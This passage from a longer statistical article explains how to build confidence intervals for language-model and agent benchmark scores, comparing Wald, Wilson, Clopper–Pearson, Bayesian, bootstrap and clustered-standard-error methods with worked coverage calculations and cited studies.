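Dividing by $R-1$ instead of $R$ removes the bias. Zhou and colleagues make this correction in their interval for fixed problems, which contained the true value 91.3 to 94.5 percent of the time. A bootstrap version without the correction did so 86.3 to 90.5 percent of the time. The MathArena study did not include the corrected formula. Its smoothed plug-in turns four correct answers out of four into a rate of 0.9, which implies a variance of 0.09 even for questions the model almost never gets wrong. This overestimates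 the variance and raises coverage to 98.54 percent.

The pooled normal interval's overall coverage is close to 95 percent, which is harder to explain. With fixed questions the interval should be too wide, as in the 0.9 and 0.1 example, and the Wilson interval, which uses the same pooled answers, does over-cover. The normal interval probably avoids this because it shrinks to zero width when every answer is correct. The strongest model on MathArena scores 97 percent on AIME 2026, a competition with 30 questions. A model with a 99 percent chance on each question would get all 120 answers right in about 30 percent of reruns, and each time its interval would contain only 100 percent and miss the true score of 99. Such misses probably offset the excess width elsewhere. If so, the pooled normal interval is too wide for models with middling scores and unreliable for the best ones, and separate coverage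 figures by score would show this.

The fitted probabilities may also make the pooled interval look better than it is, because an item response model doesn't fully capture a language model's particular strengths and weaknesses. A question that one model unexpectedly always solves might get a fitted probability of 0.7. Real success rates are therefore probably more spread out than the fitted ones, which would increase the pooled interval's unnecessary width.

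The maintainers conclude that the pooled interval is well calibrated and keep it. That is reasonable for claims about these questions, but the conclusion does not extend to new ones, and MathArena releases a new set of research questions every month. Comparing one model's March score with another model's April score requires an interval that accounts for the difference in questions.

### Majority answers and a different true value

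A method can also miss because it estimates a different quantity. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed published an example in July 2026. They simulated a language model that sorts inputs into four categories, and their target was its single-run accuracy of 70 percent. In each of 2,000 repetitions, the model labelled 200 inputs several times, and the engineers compared five bootstrap methods. One method took the most common label for each input, breaking ties at random, and then resampled the inputs. Its intervals covered the target 95.3 percent of the time with two runs per input, 6.7 percent with three, and never with five.

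The majority answer is more accurate than a single answer. In the simplest case there are only two labels and every run has a 0.70 chance of being right. The majority of three runs is correct if two or three of them are:

$$3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.7^3 = 0.441 + 0.343 = 0.784.$$

With five runs, the accuracy of the majority vote is 0.837. In the four-label simulation, the error rates imply a majority-of-three accuracy of about 0.81, which is 0.11 above the target of 0.70. The intervals extend about 0.054 to each side, so most lie entirely above the target. With two runs this gap does not arise, because the method picks one of the two labels at random when they disagree, which makes the result as accurate as a single run.

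Collecting more inputs makes the failure worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. With five runs per input, coverage was 0.4 percent at 100 inputs and zero at 200 and 400.

The majority-vote interval, not the single-run interval, is appropriate for a product that takes a majority vote. For this reason, Indeed recommends matching the aggregation to the system in use. The same applies to pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A model with a 70 percent chance of success per attempt has a pass@3 of 97.3 percent if its attempts are independent, so an interval for one of these numbers is a poor guide to the other.

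### Choosing between the targets

The fixed target suits replication. Suppose a second laboratory reruns Qwen-Turbo on the same 99 problems and gets 40 percent instead of 34.7. The 1.9-point interval is too narrow for chance in the model's answers to plausibly explain the difference, so something in the set-up must have changed, such as the prompt or a token limit. The 19-point interval for the population would easily contain the new score, and the laboratory would miss the problem. Ye also recommends the fixed target for comparing two models on the same problems, and for auditing a set of questions that matters in its own right.

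Claims about ability need the population target. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability rather than performance on specific questions, so the uncertainty must include the variation from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise computes standard errors by treating the questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population". A fixed benchmark can be badly misleading about ability, as D'Oro and colleagues showed with a script that replays recorded actions without using any input from the screen. The script scored 71.1 percent on OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-using agents whose tasks always start from the same state, and 6.9 percent on DigiWorld, where the starting state varies. A narrow interval around 71.1 percent could be valid for the OSWorld tasks, but it would not measure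 the ability to use a computer.

The population target is hard to apply because benchmark authors rarely sample from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from one website, and they call the population reading of their results an idealisation. MathArena's Apex benchmark is a harder case because its 12 problems were chosen after four particular models failed them on every attempt, and it isn't clear what larger set of problems they represent. For curated test sets like this, Indeed suggests reading the interval as a measure of how sensitive the score is to the particular items. This is a weaker claim than an estimate of ability, but it's still useful because a score that depends heavily on a few items is a poor basis for ranking models.

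Economists face the same choice when their data come in groups such as schools or regions. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) compares ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for grouping, in a sample that includes all 100 groups in the population. The grouped standard errors are much larger, and their intervals substantially over-cover. If those 100 groups had been sampled from a population of 1,000, the larger standard errors would be the correct ones. You can't tell from the sample alone which case applies, so the analyst has to say whether the conclusion is meant to hold for groups outside the sample. A benchmark author has to answer the same question about scenarios.

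Sometimes the population is finite and known. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, estimate a model's accuracy on a large bank of questions by asking only a subset. A repetition then means choosing a different subset from the same bank. They use older models' results to decide which questions to ask, and their intervals are as narrow as those from uniform random sampling with up to five times as many questions. As with the pool of Atari runs, the uncertainty from choosing a subset disappears once the sample includes the whole bank.

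An evaluator who wants both kinds of claim should compute two intervals. Widening a fixed-target interval until it also covers the population value can make it wider than necessary. When Ye did this for a measure of how many problems a model can solve at all, the intervals were about twice as wide as those from an existing method designed for the population. However, that method's guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples.

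A benchmark can also combine the two targets at different levels. D'Oro and colleagues treat DigiWorld's 15 apps as fixed, because they chose the apps deliberately, but treat the scenarios within each app as a sample. Their true value is the agent's expected success on all the scenarios each app could have, averaged over those 15 apps.

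## Pass or fail outcomes with few attempts

A confidence interval for pass-or-fail results can have poor coverage even when the scenarios don't differ. Suppose the attempts are independent and all have the same success rate $p$, as the naive interval assumes. If there are few attempts, or if $p$ is close to 0 or 100 percent, the textbook 95 percent interval, called the Wald interval, still covers the true rate much less than 95 percent of the time. There are several better alternatives.

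### Five intervals for one success rate

Let an agent pass $x$ of $n$ attempts, and write $\hat{p} = x/n$ and $z = 1.96$. In this notation, the Wald interval is $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. It uses the observed rate both as its centre and to estimate the standard error. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, does neither. For each candidate value of $p$, we compute the standard error that the score would have if that value were true, and keep the candidate if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. After three failures in three attempts, a candidate of 0.3 is 1.1 standard errors from the observed rate and stays in the interval. A candidate of 0.6 is 2.1 standard errors away and drops out. Solving for the cut-off points gives

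$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + \frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

Since $z^2$ is about 4, the centre is roughly $(x+2)/(n+4)$, which is the pass rate after adding two imaginary passes and two imaginary failures. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, suggest adding these four outcomes and then using the Wald formula:

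$$\tilde{p} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{p}(1-\tilde{p})}{n+4}}, \qquad \tilde{p} = \frac{x+2}{n+4}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the success rate at which $x$ or more passes would have a probability of 2.5 percent, and its upper limit is the rate at which $x$ or fewer passes would. This guarantees at least 95 percent coverage at every $p$. Software finds the limits from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. If $B(q; a, b)$ is the value below which a Beta$(a,b)$ variable falls with probability $q$, the interval is

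$$\left[B(0.025;\, x,\, n-x+1),\; B(0.975;\, x+1,\, n-x)\right],$$

with a lower limit of 0 when $x = 0$ and an upper limit of 1 when $x = n$.

The Bayesian alternative starts from a Beta$(a,a)$ prior. After $x$ passes in $n$ attempts, the distribution of $p$ is Beta$(x+a,\, n-x+a)$, and its middle 95 percent is the credible interval. Common choices are $a = 1$, the uniform prior, and $a = 1/2$, the Jeffreys prior.

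The methods differ most when every attempt has the same result. These are the intervals after no passes, with limits below 0 cut off at 0:

| Method | 0 of 3 | 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| Wilson | [0, 0.56] | [0, 0.16] |
| Agresti–Coull | [0, 0.62] | [0, 0.19] |
| Clopper–Pearson | [0, 0.71] | [0, 0.17] |
| Beta, uniform prior | [0.006, 0.60] | [0.001, 0.16] |

The intervals after a perfect score are mirror images of these. An agent with a 10 percent success rate has a 12 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row, and the Wald interval would then contain only zero. With one to three passes in 20 attempts, the Wald interval's lower limit is negative. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

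The credible interval leaves out 2.5 percent of the probability at each end, so it excludes a true rate of exactly 0 even when every attempt fails. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) set the lower limit of the Jeffreys interval to 0 in this case, because the interval's coverage would otherwise fall to zero as $p$ approaches 0.

### Exact coverage for three attempts

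Finding the coverage of these intervals doesn't require simulation, because $n$ attempts have only $n+1$ possible pass counts. We add up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain $p$:

$$C(p) = \sum_{x=0}^{n} I(x,p)\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x},$$

where $I(x,p)$ is 1 if the interval for $x$ passes contains $p$, and 0 otherwise. For three attempts, the sum has four terms:

| Passes | Wald | Wilson | Probability at $p$ = 0.06 | at $p$ = 0.1 | at $p$ = 0.5 |
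|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 0.56] | 83.1% | 72.9% | 12.5% |
| 1 | [−0.20, 0.87] | [0.06, 0.79] | 15.9% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 2 | [0.13, 1.20] | [0.21, 0.94] | 1.0% | 2.7% | 37.5% |
| 3 | [1, 1] | [0.44, 1] | 0.02% | 0.1% | 12.5% |

With three attempts and a true success rate of $p = 0.1$, the Wilson intervals for zero passes and one pass contain the true rate, so coverage is 72.9 + 24.3 = 97.2 percent. Among the Wald intervals, only the one for one pass contains it, so coverage is 24.3 percent. At $p = 0.5$, all four Wilson intervals contain the true rate and coverage is 100 percent. The Wald intervals for three passes and three failures exclude it, so coverage is 75 percent, the highest Wald coverage for three attempts at any success rate strictly between 0 and 1.

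The Wilson interval's coverage can also fall below the nominal 95 percent. With three attempts, the lower limit for one pass is 0.0615, so at $p = 0.06$ only the zero-pass interval contains the true rate, and coverage is 83 percent.

### Why coverage jumps

The Wilson interval's coverage at three attempts falls smoothly from 100 percent as $p$ rises from 0, because three failures become less likely. Coverage is 82.7 percent just below $p = 0.0615$. Just above that value, the one-pass interval also contains the true rate, and coverage jumps to 98.9 percent. It then falls again until the next jump at 0.208, where the two-pass interval begins. Coverage jumps like this at every interval limit.

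Changing the number of attempts moves the interval's limits, so coverage also jumps with $n$. In an example from Brown and colleagues with a true rate of 0.5 percent, the Wald interval's coverage climbs slowly to 94.5 percent at 591 attempts, then drops to 79.2 percent at 592. The drop occurs because the upper limit for exactly one pass is just above 0.5 percent at 591 attempts and just below it at 592, so the interval no longer contains the true rate. Exactly one pass has a probability of about 15 percent, so coverage falls by about 15 percentage points. By symmetry, the same happens for a model that gets 99.5 percent of questions right.

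According to Brown and colleagues, noticeable oscillation in coverage is unavoidable with pass-or-fail data unless the method deliberately adds randomness. Better methods mainly reduce the oscillation. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage is 83.5 percent with 10 attempts, at a true success rate of 1.8 percent, and 83.8 percent with 100 attempts, at a true rate of 0.2 percent. With more attempts, the dip moves closer to a true rate of zero but barely gets shallower. The Wilson interval therefore fails Neyman's looser standard of at least 95 percent coverage at every true value, while Clopper–Pearson meets it. The dips are narrow, however, and Agresti and Coull find that with 20 or more attempts, Wilson coverage is below 90 percent for at most 1 percent of possible success rates.

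### Average coverage and the large-sample objection

Bowyer and colleagues' basic experiment tested all these kinds of interval on benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, averaging coverage over many true accuracies. The Wald and bootstrap intervals covered the true accuracy too rarely, and the Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to 95 percent at all four sizes.

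Agresti and Coull had already computed the same kind of average exactly, for success rates spread uniformly between 0 and 1:

| Attempts | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Their figure of 92.2 percent for the Wald interval at 100 attempts is close to the simulation's 92.5 percent, but it averages over very different cases. With 100 questions, the Wald interval contains the true accuracy about 94 percent of the time for a model with 50 percent accuracy, but only 63 percent of the time for a model with 99 percent accuracy, which gets a perfect score in 37 percent of runs.

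The Wald interval's main fault is its position. The Wilson interval's centre lies closer to one half, which helps because an extreme observed rate is often partly luck. The Wilson interval is also narrower than the Wald interval when the observed rate is between 15 and 85 percent. Agresti and Coull tried widening the Wald interval by replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from the t distribution, a standard correction for small samples, but at five attempts this raised average coverage only from 64.1 to 66.4 percent.

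The Bayesian method assumes a uniform prior over true accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on true accuracies drawn from other distributions, including one concentrated around 83 percent. The Bayesian intervals were too wide on small data sets, but this faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. Simulations at fixed accuracies of 50, 80 and 95 percent gave similar results.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation when its assumptions hold, and they consider it appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, perform no worse on large benchmarks and do much better on small ones. They also argue that it is hard to know in advance whether a benchmark is large enough, and they worded their paper's title to avoid implying a sharp threshold.

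Older statistical results support them on this point. Some textbooks allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of passes and failures are both at least 10. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still be as low as 90.5 percent under this rule, however large the sample is. The number of questions alone is a poor guide, because a model with 99.5 percent accuracy has only five expected failures in 1,000 questions. The objection to switching to the Wilson interval is stronger for mid-range scores on large benchmarks, where the switch changes little. But switching takes little effort, since common statistics software includes the Wilson interval.

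Researchers agree less about which alternative is best. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 attempts, and the Agresti–Coull interval for more because it is the simplest. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (Kahouadji, 2025) compares sample sizes from 1 to 1,000 and finds that adding four imaginary outcomes works best at the 95 percent level. The disagreement is partly about width. The Agresti–Coull interval is slightly wider than the Wilson interval, and with fewer than about 20 attempts it is on average 2 to 4 percentage points wider than the Jeffreys interval. All of them are much better than the Wald interval, which Kahouadji says most introductory textbooks still teach.

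### High success rates and the bootstrap

Sample sizes of 10 or 20 can occur even in fairly large evaluations. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studies models that sort texts into categories. One measure of their performance is recall, the share of texts in a category that the model finds. If 10 percent of 200 labelled texts really belong to the category, the estimate of recall is based on only those 20.

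In simulations with independent texts and a true recall of 95 percent, the Wald interval and the ordinary percentile bootstrap both had 66 percent coverage at $n = 20$. At $n = 10$, coverage was 40 percent for the Wald interval and 38 percent for the bootstrap. The exact coverage of the Wald interval is 64 percent at $n = 20$ and 40 percent at $n = 10$. Almost all the misses come from perfect scores, which shrink both intervals to the single value of 100 percent. A model with a 95 percent success rate gets 20 out of 20 in 36 percent of samples, and 10 out of 10 in 60 percent.

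Anglin fixes the bootstrap by adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the sample before resampling. After 20 passes out of 20, the augmented sample has 21 passes and one failure. Resamples of 22 outcomes rarely contain more than three failures, so the interval runs from 19/22, or 86 percent, to 100 percent, and it includes the true rate of 95 percent. In Anglin's simulations, this version had coverage of about 95 percent or more at every sample size and success rate tested. Coverage can be higher than intended. For 20 attempts at a true rate of 95 percent, an exact calculation gives at least 98 percent. Adding two imaginary passes and two imaginary failures can pull the interval too far towards one half, so that its upper limit falls below a high true rate.

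For a simple pass rate, the Wilson interval serves the same purpose and needs no resampling. Its lowest coverage in Anglin's simulations was 89 percent, with 11 attempts and a true rate of 95 percent. This combination is also unlucky because the interval for 9 passes ends at 94.9 percent, just below the true rate. With 12 attempts, the interval for 10 passes ends at 95.3 percent, so it includes the true rate, and coverage rises to 98 percent.

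The repaired bootstrap is more useful for scores that aren't simple pass rates, such as F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's positive labels that are correct). In samples of 30 to 100 texts where 10 percent belonged to the category, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage for F1 rarely reached 90 percent. Anglin's version, which adds one imaginary text to each of the four combinations of true and predicted label, nearly always reached 95 percent.

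### Three rollouts per configuration in DigiWorld

D'Oro and colleagues report an even larger gap for single configurations in DigiWorld. With three rollouts, the Wald interval covered a configuration's true success rate only 25 percent of the time, while the Wilson interval's coverage was close to 95 percent. These figures don't apply to an interval for the score on the whole benchmark.

The result depends on the true success rates assumed in the simulation. D'Oro and colleagues started with about 19,500 configurations attempted by three models. The observed success rate was 0 for about 68 percent of them and 100 percent for about 32 percent. For each configuration with $k$ passes in three rollouts, they drew a "true" rate from Beta$(k + 1/2,\, 3 - k + 1/2)$, the posterior under a Jeffreys prior. They then simulated three new rollouts from that rate and computed both intervals.

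For a configuration that passed 0 out of 3 rollouts, we therefore draw the true rate from Beta(0.5, 3.5), which has a mean of 12.5 percent. Three new rollouts simulated from such a draw all fail with a probability of 72.2 percent and all pass with a probability of 1.6 percent. In both cases, the Wald interval is a single point at 0 or 1, which misses the true rate because a draw from a continuous distribution is practically never exactly 0 or 1. The Wald interval covers the true rate in nearly all of the remaining 26.2 percent of cases, which have mixed results, so its overall coverage is 25.7 percent. By symmetry, coverage is the same for configurations that started with three passes. The same calculation gives 95.3 percent for the Wilson interval.

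The reported 25 percent is therefore almost entirely a consequence of how the simulation fills in the true rates. Other assumptions give very different results for the Wald interval:

| Assumed true success rates | Wald coverage | Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Beta draws, as in the simulation | 26% | 95% |
| All exactly 0 or 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Half exactly 0 or 1, half Beta draws | 63% | 98% |
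| All 0.01 or 0.99 | 3% | 97% |

The interval [0, 0] is correct if a task is impossible for an agent, but wrong by one percentage point if the agent has a 1 percent chance of success. That one-point error lowers coverage as much as a 50-point error would. Three rollouts can't reliably distinguish an impossible task from one with a 1 percent chance of success.

The observed results also fit the Beta draws poorly. If the assumed rates were right, about 26 percent of configurations should have had one or two passes in three rollouts. Almost none did, since the all-fail and all-pass shares add up to about 100 percent. The true rates may be much closer to 0 and 1 than the simulation assumes. Alternatively, many configurations may have had only one attempt, which can only give a success rate of 0 or 100 percent. The paper's stated budget of 7,740 rollouts per model is about 1.2 per configuration,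 although its description of the simulation refers to three.

The case for the Wilson interval doesn't depend on settling this, because its coverage is at least 95 percent under all four assumptions in the table. However, with so few rollouts, the interval is too wide to show much about any one configuration. If an agent fails all three rollouts, the interval runs from 0 to 56 percent, and the agent would have to fail 73 times in a row to bring the upper limit below 5 percent.

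## Why differences between scenarios break the naive interval

Switching from the Wald to the Wilson interval doesn't help when rollouts are not independent. Both formulas use the number of rollouts as the sample size, so they treat 20 scenarios with 50 rollouts each as 1,000 independent attempts. If the scenarios differ in difficulty, the interval can be far too narrow for the population target, which is the expected success rate over all scenarios of a certain kind. We can predict its coverage from the number of rollouts per scenario and the share of the variance that lies between scenarios.

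### Splitting the variance of a score

Suppose a benchmark has $S$ scenarios, drawn at random from a large population, with $m$ rollouts each. Scenario $s$ has a success rate of $p_s$. Every rollout uses a new random configuration, so differences between configurations are part of the chance variation between rollouts. Write $\theta$ for the mean of $p_s$ in the population and $\tau^2$ for its variance. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the score $\hat{p}$ into two parts:

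$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(\text{E}[\hat{p} \mid p_1,\dots,p_S])}_{\text{between scenarios}} + \underbrace{\text{E}[\text{Var}(\hat{p} \mid p_1,\dots,p_S)]}_{\text{within scenarios}} = \frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\text{E}[p_s(1-p_s)]}{Sm}.$$

As in the earlier example with two scenarios, more rollouts per scenario shrink only the within-scenario part.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the same split for tasks and repeated attempts. In its example population, an agent succeeds 20 percent of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80 percent of the time on the rest. The agent's mean success rate is 0.35, the variance between tasks is 0.0675, and the variance within a task is 0.16. With ten tasks from this population, even unlimited attempts at each task would leave a standard error of $\sqrt{0.0675/10}$,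 or about 8 percentage points.

The two kinds of variance add up to $\theta(1-\theta)$, the variance of a single attempt at a randomly chosen scenario. The share that lies between scenarios is the intraclass correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

It is also the ordinary correlation between two rollouts of the same scenario. It is 0 if all scenarios have the same success rate, and 1 if the agent always passes some scenarios and always fails the others. In the example above it is 0.0675/0.2275, or about 0.30. Substituting $\rho$ into the variance of the score gives

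$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{Sm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

The naive formula estimates the fraction. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which Anglin traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Survey researchers had the same problem when they interviewed several people in each neighbourhood. With five rollouts per scenario and a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 2, so 500 rollouts are only as informative as 250 independent ones.

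### From a wrong standard error to a coverage rate

Suppose a method's standard error is $r$ times the true one, and the score is unbiased and roughly normal. The interval contains $\theta$ whenever the score lands within $1.96\,r$ true standard errors of it. The probability of this is

$$\text{coverage} = 2\Phi(1.96\,r) - 1,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A standard error that is 10 percent too small reduces coverage only to 92 percent, but one that is half the right size reduces it to 67 percent.

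For the naive interval, $r$ is one divided by the square root of the design effect. The table shows the rule's results for a benchmark with 100 scenarios, a mean success rate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 between scenarios. The correlation is therefore 0.0625/0.25 = 0.25.

| Rollouts per scenario | Design effect | True standard error (points) | Naive standard error (points) | Coverage of the naive interval |
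|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 92% |
| 5 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 83% |
| 20 | 5.75 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 59% |
| 81 | 21 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 33% |

With one rollout per scenario, as in the earlier example with easy and hard scenarios, the naive interval has the right coverage because the naive variance $\theta(1-\theta)$ already includes the differences between scenarios.

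Repeating the same scenarios improves the estimate slightly but makes the naive interval much worse. Going from one rollout per scenario to 81 makes the naive interval nine times narrower, but only halves the true standard error, which can never fall below $\tau/\sqrt{S}$ (2.5 points here). In general, unlimited rollouts shrink the true standard error to $\sqrt{\rho}$ times its value with one rollout, as Indeed notes in its guidance on the number of runs.

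Adding scenarios doesn't fix the coverage, because the design effect doesn't depend on the number of scenarios, $S$. With 20 rollouts per scenario, going from 100 to 10,000 scenarios would make the naive interval ten times narrower, but it would still contain the true value only 59 percent of the time. The Wald interval's small-sample problems, by contrast, fade as the benchmark grows.

The rule agrees well with simulations. Zhou and colleagues simulated five runs per problem, and the naive interval covered the population mean 60 to 72 percent of the time. The rule gives 62 percent for a correlation of 1, the highest possible, and 72 percent for a correlation of 0.57. Anglin's unadjusted intervals had about 65 percent coverage with 30 texts per person and a correlation of 0.11, for which the rule gives 66 percent. D'Oro and colleagues simulated 81 rollouts per scenario and report 17 percent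 coverage for a bootstrap that resamples only rollouts.

### How large the correlation is in practice

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports intraclass correlations on two benchmarks, with most models run 64 times on each question. On GAIA, which tests agents on questions that need reasoning and tools, the correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. On a sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether models can find and combine facts from several documents, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. The table's value of 0.25 is therefore fairly mild.

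The correlation was proposed as a measure of an agent's consistency, so a high value is desirable in an agent. But the more consistent an agent is, the lower the coverage of the naive interval, which pools its repeated runs. On the hardest GAIA questions, a search agent based on GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6 percent and a correlation of 0.30, and one based on GPT-5 had 44.2 percent and 0.63. At 64 runs per question, the rule gives the naive interval a coverage of about 34 percent for the GPT-4o agent and 24 percent for the GPT-5 agent. These figures are rough because this level of GAIA has only 26 questions and the GPT-4o agent's accuracy is close to zero.

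This mistake is easy to make. The same paper's section on confidence intervals recommends the naive formula, with the number of questions times the number of runs as the sample size, and suggests at least five runs. Two pages later, Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance correctly, treating the questions as a sample from a larger population. They use the split to compare two ways of allocating 400 runs when the variance between questions is five times the variance within them. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running ten questions 40 times each, although the naive formula would give the same standard error for both.

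A low correlation reduces the harm from using the naive interval but doesn't eliminate it. In Indeed's simulated classifier, the correlation is only about 0.025. The naive interval's coverage would then be about 94 percent with five runs per input, but would fall to 74 percent with 81 runs.

### Scenarios that come in families

One rollout per scenario is safe only if the scenarios are drawn independently. If the benchmark's author picks families of scenarios and then writes several for each, outcomes within a family are correlated, and the design effect applies again with the family's size in place of $m$. Even a small correlation matters when families are large. Suppose a benchmark has families of 20 scenarios, each attempted once, and the families' average success rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 around a mean of 0.5. The correlation is only 0.04, but the design effect is 1.76 and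 the naive interval's coverage is 86 percent.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automated code auditing, includes a test set of 110 instances from 56 problems. The study computes its main intervals by resampling whole problems, and labels the Wilson intervals beside them as too narrow. If two instances of the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be about 1.5 and the naive interval's coverage about 89 percent. Another test set in the study has 150 instances from 143 problems, so the grouping would hardly matter there.

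D'Oro and colleagues warn that a benchmark of $N$ tasks tried once each is not equivalent to $N$ coin flips, because tasks in the same app share screens and navigation patterns. This is right if the apps are a sample from a larger set. But they define their target with DigiWorld's 15 apps fixed, so the choice of apps adds no random error. With one attempt per scenario and the same number of scenarios in each app, the naive interval for that target would, if anything, be slightly too wide.

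Outcomes can also share causes unrelated to the tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) splits the variance in results from 22 agent benchmarks and finds that the choice of scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, can change an evaluation's conclusions. If a claim about a model is meant to hold for any reasonable scaffold, all the results from one scaffold form a single group, and adding tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of scaffold.

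### Clustered standard errors

Social scientists have long used clustered standard errors for grouped data. Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended them for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, mainly for benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage of text or translate one question into several languages. For outcomes $y_{gi}$ in groups $g$, with an overall average of $\bar{y}$ and $N$ outcomes in total, the formula is

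$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_i (y_{gi} - \bar{y})\Big)^2}.$$

For each group, we add up the outcomes' deviations from the average and square the sum. Positive and negative deviations mostly cancel within a group if the outcomes are independent, but if the outcomes share a cause, the deviations tend to have the same sign and the standard error grows. The formula works without an estimate of the correlation and allows groups of different sizes. When every scenario has the same number of rollouts, it reduces to a standard error computed from the spread of the scenario averages.

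The difference was large in some of Miller's results for Anthropic models. The last column applies the coverage rule, assuming the clustered standard error is correct.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Implied coverage of the naive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 48% |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 92% |
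| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 70% |

All three benchmarks have thousands of questions, so small samples don't explain the problem. Miller concluded that the reading comprehension intervals in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models were probably too narrow. Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question, and recommends averaging each question's answers, then computing the standard error from those averages.

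Clustered standard errors need many groups, because the groups are the independent pieces of evidence. With five scenarios and 1,000 rollouts each, the formula estimates the spread between scenarios from five numbers. The estimated variance is on average too small by a factor of $(S-1)/S$, and it also varies a lot from one benchmark to the next. If the scenario averages were normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors on each side would have these coverage rates:

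| Scenarios | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 85% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 95% |

For normal data, dividing by $S-1$ and replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from the t distribution restores 95 percent coverage. The multiplier is 2.78 for five scenarios and 2.09 for 20. Coverage can be lower than the table suggests for pass-or-fail data. If an agent always passes 80 percent of the scenarios in a population and always fails the rest, it passes all five sampled scenarios 33 percent of the time. The interval then has zero width, whatever the multiplier. These problems shrink when there are many groups. In Indeed's simulation with 200 inputs and five runs each, a normal interval based on the input averages covered the true accuracy 94.7 percent of the time.

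### A test with few groups

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on small simulated benchmarks with grouped questions. Each data set came from this model:

$$\theta \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1), \quad d \sim \text{Gamma}(1,1), \quad \theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\, d(1-\theta)\big), \quad y_{i,t} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's overall accuracy, which the interval should contain, and $\theta_t$ is its accuracy on group $t$, such as the questions about one passage. The group accuracies have variance $\theta(1-\theta)/(1+d)$, so the intraclass correlation is $1/(1+d)$. When $d$ is large, the model is about equally accurate on every group, and when $d$ is close to zero, it is almost always right on some groups and almost always wrong on others.

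They compared normal, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each in a simple version that ignores the groups and a clustered version that accounts for them. They also tested the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which ignore the groups. On small data sets, neither normal interval had the right coverage. Only the Bayesian interval based on the grouped model did well at all sample sizes. On larger benchmarks with the same kind of grouping, the clustered normal interval's coverage should become accurate as the number of groups grows, but the simple one's should not.

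The successful method models the number of correct answers in each group with a beta-binomial distribution, which has a known formula for the probability of each count given $\theta$ and $d$. A program draws 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the prior and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts. It then resamples the values of $\theta$ according to these weights and takes the middle 95 percent as the interval. This took at most about 200 milliseconds in the reported tests, and the same code works for rollouts grouped by scenario.

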